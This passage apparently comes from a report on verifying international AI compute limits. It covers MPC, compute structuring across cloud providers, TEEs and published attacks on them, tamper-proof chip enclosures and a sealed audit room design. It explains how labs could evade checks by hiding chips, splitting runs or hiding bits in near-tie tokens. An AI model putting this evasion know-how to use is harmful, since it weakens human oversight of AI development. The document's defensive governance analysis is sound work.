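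The survey grew from 69 companies with 112,600 employees in 2016 to 134 companies with 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual pay in 2021, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* reports that by 2025 women in Greater Boston earned 12 cents less per dollar than men, compared with 21 cents less in the previous survey.

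Massachusetts then chose the university to build a statewide version for a law that requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit pay data. This is a closer precedent for a compute limit than the auction, because a government is using MPC to collect figures that companies must report.

Satellite operators have a similar problem, since they want to avoid collisions but may not want to reveal their exact orbits. Researchers at the Estonian company Cybernetica built a prototype that calculates the probability of a collision from secret-shared orbits. The prototype was only a trial, and it needed floating-point arithmetic, which is much slower in MPC than arithmetic on whole numbers.

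Adding up the compute of a dozen labs would be an easier calculation than the Danish auction, which ran on 2008 computers. The participants' honesty would be harder to reproduce. The farmers wanted the auction to work and the employers in the Boston survey had volunteered, but a lab that has exceeded a limit has a strong reason to enter a false figure.

### Proposals for AI compute

Few proposals use MPC to verify compute limits, and none has got much beyond an idea. Nobody appears to have published a full protocol for pooling labs' training totals, even though the calculation is simple. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the broader task as unsolved: developers need a way to verify which chips they used and for how long, and cloud companies need one to show which models their customers trained, both without exposing private data or trade secrets.

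A developer might split one training run across several cloud companies, much as bank customers break a large payment into small ones to avoid a reporting rule ("structuring"). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that one company can detect a split across its own data centres fairly easily, but that several companies would have to combine their records to detect a split between them. It calls for a privacy-preserving way to exchange this information, partly because sharing details about clients could breach competition law, but it doesn't specify a protocol.

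The same paper argues that splitting a run would be hard if the threshold were just above the size of current models. A new generation typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. This argument is reasonable for very large runs, but two providers would be enough to hide a run slightly above the threshold. Technical progress may also weaken the argument. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that recent methods have made it more feasible to train a large model on scattered hardware.

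The most detailed plan for catching such splits, in Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (2026), relies on reporting by cloud companies rather than MPC. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and that all of them verify their customers' identities. The companies would report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator, using customer identifiers in place of legal names. The regulator could then look for jobs that belong together, including a sequence in which each provider continues training from the previous provider's weights. The plan aims to slow evaders down, and Seferis and Fist would count it as effective if it stretched a secret run from at most 18 months to three years or more, by which time the resulting model would be out of date.

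Identifiers hide names but not the size and timing of each job, which may be enough to identify a well-known lab. The Danish team considered a similar shortcut, in which one party would have seen all the bids without the bidders' names. They rejected it because Danisco would still have learned a great deal about the market from the bids.

MPC could reveal less. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider and 5 × 10^25 at another. Each amount is below the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the total is above it. The providers could first run a *private set intersection*, an established type of protocol that finds the names on both lists and keeps the rest hidden. For each match, they could secret-share the customer's usage and test whether the sum exceeds the threshold. Exchanging hashed names would be simpler but unsafe, because so few companies train models of this size that a provider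 could guess them all. A developer who rented the chips through two apparently unrelated companies would still avoid detection, because the names wouldn't match.

False inputs are less of a problem when cloud companies supply the data than when labs report on themselves. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates these records as difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify. But several leading labs own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do, which gives both sides a reason to misreport. The paper suggests direct inspection for such cases, and mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a possible tool.

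Other proposals would use cryptography to require several keyholders to approve a training run before it starts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a system in which regulators, independent auditors or an international body would hold digital votes and vetoes. It calls the idea speculative and possibly justified only in extreme scenarios. Such a system could stop one actor from taking a dangerous step alone, but it could also give each veto holder enormous power.

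The simplest version collects a separate signature from each keyholder and needs no MPC. With MPC, the keyholders could instead hold shares of one signing key and produce a signature together without assembling the key. Shamir's method would let any two of three governments approve a run, so no single government could block it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no prototype of any version and rates the whole approach as speculative. Designers would still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when a keyholder doesn't respond.

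Bluemke and colleagues describe how a lab could use MPC to share control of the model itself with an outside party, which would then know how and when the lab used it. They present this as a way for a lab to show that it is complying with a rule. The outside party would get evidence about the model's use, but not about how much compute went into training it.

### The OpenMined demonstration

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran an experiment with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). They wanted to test a model on a set of questions without showing the model to the institute or the questions to Anthropic. People sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that rival organisations can already check AI systems without sharing secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes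 the set-up as multi-party computation through secure enclaves, but hardware, not secret sharing, protected the model and questions. Both went into a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a rented server with an Nvidia H100 chip, and the server did the calculation on the actual data there.

The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The rest was spent preparing the calculation and getting both sides to approve it. Harack writes that the approach could be used at scale today, but this small trial can't support that claim. OpenMined itself says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation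 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial didn't reach the central goal of protecting two organisations' confidential assets.

A 2026 test did protect real secrets. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret, on private prompts about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The model again processed the prompts inside a TEE.

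*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses Yao's two millionaires to explain how a TEE can do the job of MPC. One millionaire starts a protected server with a short public program that accepts two bank balances, announces which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the chip's signed report to confirm that the server is running that program, and then send their balances. They have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them, whereas with secret sharing they would rely on mathematics and on the parties holding the shares not colluding.

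Testing an AI model this way is harder, because each side's code may contain secrets and the other side can't read all of it. The designers therefore let a party hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This proved too much work in the Gemini test, so the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), one of the evaluators, accepted some Google code that was neither readable nor restricted to approved functions. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the server was running, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the designers intended.

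Neither test measured training compute. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could add up labs' totals, but like MPC, it could not detect that a lab had entered 4 when its true total was 40.

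## Hidden chips and undeclared work

A lab can give a valid proof that it trained one model with 5×10^25 FLOP while it trains a larger one in another building, because the proof covers only the run behind the lab's commitments. Ruling out other runs requires accounting for every chip the lab controls, and no calculation on the records a lab supplies can show that those records are complete.

The proof lacks *coverage*, the share of the prover's real computing that the evidence accounts for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how to raise coverage through *compute accounting*, in which the verifier checks that the declared work adds up to what the known chips could have done and that there are no other chips. The paper favors counting chips over electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space to track.

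If the verifier knows of 98 per cent of the chips and can explain 99 per cent of what those chips did, its coverage is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent. A cheating prover would put its hidden work wherever the checks are weakest, so an agreement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. The prover could also hide a little work from each check, so the paper suggests a safety margin, such as making each check sensitive to violations half as large as the one the agreement forbids.

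### What a hidden one per cent can do

Whether 97 per cent is enough depends on the size of the fleet. The time a hidden run needs is

time = limit / (hidden chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where *utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. One per cent of the site is 100 chips. At full speed they do 10^17 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the usual US one, so a verifier might well ignore it.

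In a fleet of a million chips, one per cent is 10,000 chips, and they reach 10^26 FLOP in the same 116 days.

Real training runs below the chips' peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports utilisation from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work, with about 50 per cent common in training. The 400 trillion operations a second used earlier for Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to about 40 per cent utilisation.

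| Utilisation | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100% | 116 days |
| 50% | 231 days |
| 40% | 289 days |
| 10% | 3.2 years |

A verifier can rearrange the formula to find the coverage it needs. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 8,000 chips can do 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of that size in a fleet of a million chips, the verifier must account for more than 99.2 per cent of the computing. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the figure rises to 99.92 per cent.

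### Accounting for the chips on record

For the chips it knows about, the verifier needs a record of what each one did and an independent measurement to check it against. Low utilisation makes this comparison difficult. Over 30 days, a site with 10,000 chips could do at most 2.6×10^25 FLOP. Suppose the lab declares a single run of 1.04×10^25 FLOP, 40 per cent of that maximum, and proves it. All 10,000 chips may have worked on the run at 40 per cent utilisation, or 8,000 may have done it at 50 per cent, leaving 2,000 free for other work. The declaration is true in both cases, so a verifier that cannot tell 40 per cent utilisation from 50 per cent could miss the use of a fifth of the site's chips. At 50 per cent utilisation, those 2,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in under four months.

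*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, as one remedy, that the verifier assume the lab worked efficiently. The verifier credits the declared run with only the chip-hours it would have needed at the best utilisation achievable in practice, and the lab has to explain the rest. An honest lab with inefficient code would fail this test. The paper suggests that the verifier could help such a lab speed up its code, but between rival states that would mean handing over technology.

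A verifier could also estimate a chip's total operations by multiplying the energy it uses by the number of operations it does per unit of energy. But that number depends on the type of arithmetic, the clock speed, the traffic to memory and the temperature. Meta noticed that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is already more than the share of computing the verifier is looking for.

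Power readings also include repeated work. Labs often recompute intermediate results during training because fetching stored ones can be slower. Rerunning the whole forward pass raises the total from the usual six operations per weight per token to eight. A lab could falsely claim to do this and use a quarter of its measured operations for undeclared work. The verifier could cap recomputation, though a complete ban would make training much less efficient.

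A third approach compares the detailed pattern of a chip's activity with the pattern its declared work should produce. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses the current in a cable from outside. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's current and trained a detector only on permitted activity, either idling or answering users' questions. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

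The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. The quality of the reference recording matters even more. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the recording had included training, the monitor could miss later training with no sign of a problem. Someone other than the operator would therefore have to supervise the recording.

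A test that detects any training would suit a site that may only run finished models. A FLOP limit would let training continue up to a certain size, but *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that this arguably makes the limit harder to check. Checking either rule requires a way to account for undeclared computing.

Network readings offer a second way to monitor the same chips. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné and colleagues uses them to tie a proof to real traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses them more broadly to show that a cluster ran only its declared workloads, but leaves open whether those workloads were allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that recording all the traffic between individual chips would require new versions of the networking hardware. Devices placed further from the chips are easier to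 add but capture less of the traffic.

The verifier also has to account for work that isn't AI. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to verify because anyone can check the output quickly. For other jobs, the verifier might rerun a sample or ask the lab to use ordinary processors instead. It can also use common sense to question implausible claims, such as the paper's example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

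### Looking for the chips that aren't

Even a precise meter is useless on a chip that nobody has registered. A register would list each chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample for missing chips. Sampling can't reveal a chip that was never listed, so the verifier also needs production figures from the manufacturers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Losing track of one in every 200 chips would leave 10,000 of two million unaccounted for, enough for the hidden run in the table. For chips bought before the register existed, the verifier would have to trace owners and locations afterwards, which according to the paper is possible for many of them.

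States may be more willing to share a register of data centres than training records, because the register contains no models or algorithms. A rival could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

To find an unregistered site, a verifier could use satellite images, public information and the records of companies that supply data centres. Someone could avoid the satellites by building underground or under water, but few companies have built underwater data centres, and each would have employees who might talk. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended in August 2026 that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute, which would not depend on another state's consent. A government that detects a violation this way may struggle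 to convince others, because it won't want to reveal its sources.

Large training projects also involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the contributors named in published papers and finds 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might report a violation if they could do so safely. The paper proposes that employees regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. A state could still confine a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and such a project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

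### The part cryptography can play

Cryptography can protect and connect these pieces of evidence, but it can't produce all of them:

| What the verifier must establish | Evidence from outside the records | What cryptography adds |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists every chip | Factory counts, inspections, intelligence, informants | A commitment to the register that allows checks of single entries |
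| Known chips did only declared work | Power and network readings, seals, site visits | Signed readings, and proofs that the declared work matches them |
| Declared work stayed within the limit | Reruns of selected steps | A zero-knowledge proof of the FLOP count |

A Merkle tree would suit the register well. A state could publish the root and keep the list private. An inspector who found a chip in a data centre would read its serial number, and the state would have to show that the number was in the tree. The inspector could check this without learning where any other chip was. The state could also prove in zero knowledge that the listed chips had a certain total capacity and that its declared work accounted for 99 per cent of that capacity.

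If 10,000 chips are missing from the tree, the proof about the total will still be valid, just as a false figure from one lab goes unnoticed in a joint calculation.

Chips that sign their own records would narrow the problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors its activity. The signed records from many chips could be combined to show that a model used less than X FLOP, or that no model above the limit had ever trained on a particular set of these chips. This would be a real advance on proofs about one run, but it would not cover chips outside the set, including older chips without the enclosure.

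Every version of this verification still requires physical security and inspections. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring equipment that labs could add to existing hardware, but it treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, because someone has to confirm that the devices are installed and wired correctly. Inspectors may also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

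### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, wants companies to start keeping accounts of this kind without waiting for a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses. Outside auditors would confirm that the computing they can see matches the report and that none is hidden from them. Lifland argues that almost any rule on AI development needs this, even one that doesn't mention compute, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

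A companion study by Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describes how a company can account for its compute. The company logs every job with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible, and details such as the model or the data. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours. Then it sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and estimates how much capacity was idle. The company in their example uses 64 per cent of its compute for research on capabilities and 19 per cent to serve customers, while 7 per cent is idle.

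The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe around 30 projects from its non-capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If only a hundredth did, the probability would be 26 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

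Dean and Larsen consider this baseline too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a design estimate, not the result of a trial. It covers error in the reported division of compute and does not directly measure the FLOP used for any one model. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about computing outside the company and capabilities work classified as something else, since both can happen without anyone deciding to lie.

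Six per cent could matter a great deal for a compute limit. If the figure applies to everything a company runs, a company with a million chips could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

The disclosures have a different purpose, though. Larsen and Dean's blog version of the study proposes capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, although they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21, still far below the 64 in the example. But a company with a million chips could stay under the cap and do about 1.9×10^27 FLOP of capabilities work in a year,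 enough for nineteen training runs at the US threshold. The accounts would help enforce a limit on training runs only if they also recorded how much compute went into each model.

### How much doubt to accept

No accounting system will reach 100 per cent, so the parties have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each on-site inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The two governments disagreed about other things too, and the talks failed.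 The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections.

Experts could not have settled the question, because the same risk of detection might deter one party and not another. Suppose each inspection independently has a one in five chance of exposing a hidden data centre. Three inspections would find it with probability 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 per cent, and seven with probability 79 per cent. A 49 per cent risk might deter a company that faced ruinous fines, but might not deter a state that expected a lasting advantage from winning.

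Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain number of FLOP, and a joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. The agreement would aim to give each side warning of what the other was doing, and would not stop either from training larger models. Verification could therefore be somewhat less demanding, because a missed run does less harm when the other side is free to train one too. When a run is detected still matters, since in the example with 10,000 hidden chips at 40 per cent utilisation, evidence that arrives after ten months comes too late to stop the run.

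The parties also need a procedure for unclear evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous signs. It recommends testing a monitoring system to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and agreeing in advance on steps of further disclosure, after which the parties decide whether the cause was a technical fault or malice. Power meter readings are noisy, so a verifier relying on them would probably use this procedure often.

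A total shutdown would need much less verification machinery, since a chip that should be off has no declared work to subtract. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert whose *Recent work on AI workload verification* reviews the field, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. However, a shutdown would not reveal undiscovered sites.

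### Distant sites and better algorithms

The rule is also becoming harder to maintain because developers are getting better at training one model across scattered sites. A verifier might have to find a hundred buildings with 100 chips each, rather than one with 10,000, and none of the hundred would stand out on a satellite image. Slow connections between the sites reduce utilisation, and at 10 per cent utilisation the hidden run in the table would take more than three years. That time will shrink as the methods improve.

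*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that chip tracking and whistleblowers will remain useful against scattered training, because neither depends on finding a large building. Exemptions for small owners would need care. If the register ignored anyone with fewer than 101 chips, a hundred exempt owners with 100 chips each could supply all 10,000. Even if the chips are declared, the verifier still has to add the pieces of the run together, as it does when a developer splits a run between cloud companies.

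As algorithms improve, developers can get the same results from less compute, so a fixed compute limit becomes a weaker proxy for capability. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. After three years, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be as capable as one that would have needed 8×10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep capability at its original level, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10^26 to 1.25×10^25 FLOP.

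A lower limit requires the verifier to account for a larger share of the computing. A hidden run that once needed 8,000 chips for a year would now need 1,000, so in a fleet of a million chips the required share would rise from 99.2 to 99.9 per cent. If chips had also doubled in speed, the run would need only 500. A verification system that was adequate when the parties signed the agreement could fail within a few years, even if nobody tampered with it.

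*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that such rules probably can't keep a given capability out of reach forever, but they can let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. States that wanted more time could also restrict chip manufacturing, and perhaps large experiments on algorithms, at considerable cost.

Those experiments matter because a limit on single training runs does not cover them. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which researchers keep improving their algorithms while large runs wait for approval. Capability could jump suddenly when approval came, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. A rule that also counted experiments would reduce this risk, but the verifier would have to account for thousands of small jobs instead of a few very large ones.

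The parties would also need to agree on what else counts towards the limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for accounting standards that are practical and hard to game, and that don't discourage companies from managing risks responsibly. These aims can conflict. If safety tests count, a lab has a reason to run fewer of them. If they don't, it has a reason to describe other work as safety testing, and the verifier would need to see enough of the work to check.

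## Secure chips and sealed audit rooms in place of proofs

Checking what a computing job did requires a machine to process the lab's secret data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab's own computers do this, but proving a whole frontier training run still takes far too much computation. Four other approaches replace the proof with a physical barrier that keeps the data secret. The barrier may be part of the chip, a tamper-proof case around the chip, a neutral building, or a sealed room inside the lab's own data centre.

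### Trusted execution environments

Companies that rent cloud servers use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to stop the server's owner from reading their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes their main features. The chip isolates a program so that nothing else on the server, including the software that manages it, can read the program's data. Much of that data has to be sent to separate memory chips, so the processor first encrypts it with a key that no program can read. The manufacturer also fuses a unique secret key into each chip so that an attestation can be traced to genuine hardware.

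An attestation contains a *measurement*, a hash that the chip builds up as it starts. Suppose a server loads its firmware (basic control software), then an operating system, then a program that trains a model and counts the FLOP. In simplified form, the chip calculates

M₁ = H(firmware)

M₂ = H(M₁, operating system)

M₃ = H(M₂, training program)

The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with M₃, so the lab can't reuse an old report. A verifier that has approved the code can calculate the correct value of M₃, and changing a single line of the program would change that value. In principle, a lab could show that it had kept to a compute limit by running an approved program that signs its own FLOP count.

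The attestation shows only what the chip loaded. Someone still has to check that the source code counts correctly and that building it produces the same hash. The measurement may also omit something important, such as a setting that changes what the program does. The security firm Trail of Bits found such omissions to be a major source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. In a training program, an unmeasured setting might switch the counter off. Because the chip takes the measurement at the start, an attacker who breaks into the operating system later can alter the program without changing M₃.

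Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for a compute limit. One server can run several isolated environments, and none of them can detect the others. A lab could send the verifier a valid attestation from one while training an undeclared model in another. Gloria Z suggests that the chip's performance counters, which record how busy it is, could help expose this. But researchers have used those counters to extract secrets from TEEs, so giving the verifier access to them could leak the data the TEE is meant to protect.

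TEEs also have a poor security record. Some attacks need only software. Plundervolt, for example, used a processor's own voltage controls to cause small errors in its calculations, which exposed secret keys. Other attacks need a device on the wires between the processor and its memory. To save time, many TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same string, so someone watching the wires can recognise repeated values and deduce the secret. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack of this kind that used less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including Intel keys that sign attestations, and showed how to undermine the attestation of Nvidia AI chips attached to such servers. Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, needed a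 device costing about $50.

Chip makers generally don't design these products to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a dishonest administrator or another tenant and can rely on locked cages and cameras to keep intruders away from the wires. Under a compute limit, however, the lab owns the building and has a reason to attack. With a stolen attestation key, it could sign a report about a training run that never took place inside a TEE. Gloria Z considers today's TEEs unacceptably vulnerable for a treaty between hostile states, though she thinks most of the weaknesses can be fixed. She is less sure what to do about the manufacturers, who could use their own signing keys to forge a report without a chip.

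The main advantage of TEEs is that they are already in use. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to run AI models on private data, and Nvidia has built them into its AI chips since the H100. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve them even without a treaty. The double-blind test of a Gemini model showed that a TEE can protect a real company's weights during an evaluation. But research systems that use TEEs for verification have so far worked with small models, and a frontier model has to run across many chips, each of which needs its own attestation.

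### A guarantee processor beside each chip

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple try to close the coverage gap with *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, the tamper-proof enclosures mentioned earlier. In the version they favour, the second chip in each enclosure, called a guarantee processor, sits on the data paths to and from the AI chip. It can therefore count all the AI chip's work, not just the work of one attested program, and block work that breaks an agreed rule. If sensors in the enclosure detect drilling or cutting, the device erases its keys or disables the chip, so an attacker who reached the wires would have useless hardware.

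"Flexible" means the parties can update the rules. A guarantee processor that enforces a limit of 10^26 FLOP this year could enforce 10^25 the next, which would help as algorithms improve. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that rival states can study it before they rely on it. Gloria Z finds some precedent in OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security chips, and says that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

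Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Researchers have built hidden flaws into a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that adds no circuits and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control scientists spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. A guarantee processor would be more complicated than those chips because it must follow the work of an AI chip at full speed.

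Specially designed chips would also take six to ten years to develop, according to Peigné and colleagues. FlexHEG's designers describe simpler versions, including firmware changes to existing chips, but these give up much of the physical protection. The full design has not reached production, and even if it did, the millions of AI chips already in use would lack the enclosure.

### A neutral data centre

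The two sides could secure one building instead of every chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre where the parties open and test records that the lab has already committed to. Shavit's fallback, a shared computing cluster, is similar. The lab would train its model on ordinary chips in its own data centre and publish commitments as it went. Later, it would bring the weights, data and code for a chosen part of the run to the neutral site, where computers would check them against the commitments, repeat the calculation and release only the result.

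Using a small neutral site requires little change to the lab's own chips, and the site is easier to guard than a hundred large ones. But the lab has to send its secrets off-site. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, take up 810 gigabytes and fit on a single portable drive, so they would be easy to carry to the neutral site but also easy to steal on the way.

The parties would also have to agree on the computers in the building. If one state supplies them, the other will suspect a hidden flaw, and both may suspect one if a third country supplies them. Inspecting the machines doesn't remove the suspicion, for the same reason that inspecting a guarantee processor doesn't. And since the neutral site holds only what the lab brings, the verifier needs some evidence from the original data centre that the records describe work actually done there.

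### Cankaya's design

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, addresses both problems in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026). The design collects evidence at the lab's data centre while the work is going on, and it never asks two rivals to trust the same chip. Each side brings its own computers, and a result counts only if the computers agree. The design works as follows:

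1. The lab groups its chips into units, each connected to the outside world only through monitored optical cables. A splitter, a simple piece of fused glass, copies the light in the cable to a *tap* that belongs to the verifier.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets. It has no software and doesn't interpret the contents. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. The lab stores the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a *manifest* of which hashes belong to which job.
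4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its challenge through a one-way link into a sealed room in the lab's data centre. The parties monitor every link that enters or leaves the room.
5. The lab supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model and whatever else is needed to repeat the job. Three small groups of computers receive identical copies. The lab trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last.
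6. Each group checks the data against the hashes, runs the job again and tests whether it complied with the rules.
7. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room through another split cable, so that both sides see exactly the same message.

The verifier's tap sees everything the lab sends and receives, so the lab needs to be certain that the tap passes on only hashes. Each piece of traffic has only one correct hash, so the lab can compute it from its own copy and compare it with what the tap sent. This closes the subliminal channel that Simmons found in signatures that include a random value. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light. To prevent this, the lab's own equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as new light, in batches or after random delays. Another splitter returns a copy to the tap so that the verifier's equipment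 can check that the lab forwarded the right hashes. This arrangement does the same job as Desmedt's active warden of 1988.

Both sides have to inspect the glass splitters and the one-way links, which contain no logic. A microscope is enough to check a splitter, and inspectors who need to cut one open can replace it. They also check the cabling, guard the perimeter and watch who enters, so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

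A side may not fully trust its own AI chips either, since few countries can make them. Cankaya deals with this by splitting the work between a fast machine and a small, simple computer that its owner does trust. The simple computer sends the fast machine the inputs of a job but not the output the lab has claimed, so the fast machine can return a matching answer only by doing the calculation. The simple computer then compares the two answers, a task so basic that mathematicians can formally verify the hardware that does it.

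Requiring all three groups to agree protects the lab's secrets, except for a small leak. A corrupted computer on the verifier's side could disagree on purpose, and the verifier would see that the audit had produced no verdict. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate. The choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. If the agreement tolerated five faults in 1,000 audits, the computer could choose those five in about 8 trillion ways, enough to signal 43 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the 6.5 trillion bits in Llama's weights, but it is a sixth of a 256-bit encryption key, so a lab would be wise to keep its keys out of the room.

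The lab might also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Jammers, filters and shielding can reduce such a channel but not eliminate it, so Cankaya aims to keep it below thousands of bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out Llama's weights would take about 200 years. But a token takes only roughly 17 bits, so the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens a second, enough for someone outside to secretly use a model hidden in the data centre. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, since even a few bits leaking from it to the verifier could matter, but the room may be as small as three racks of servers.

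### Results that don't match exactly

All this works only if the sealed room can repeat a job and get the same answer. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and so round differently. Peigné and colleagues would make the lab fix the order. Cankaya argues that for inference it is enough for the lab to avoid calculations whose order depends on which chip finishes first, and to record five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the lab divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the last, a single whole number, changes while a model is in service. Software can then imitate the original order of additions, even on a different kind of chip. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator he has not yet tried to optimize for speed.

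Where an exact match isn't possible, the verifier can use statistics. When two candidates for a language model's next token have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can decide which one the model picks, so a rerun may produce a different token even if the lab was honest. The verifier could therefore accept any token whose score in the rerun is within a small margin of the best. A lab that had secretly used another model would produce many tokens outside that margin. DiFR, an existing method, can use this approach to test with high statistical confidence whether a text came from the claimed model.

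The margin also lets a dishonest lab hide information in its tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred is a near tie, and the lab can choose either candidate without failing the check. It can then hide one bit in every hundred tokens, or 10,000 bits in a million tokens, and use them to carry the results of undeclared work past the tap. Cankaya prefers exact repetition because it removes this channel.

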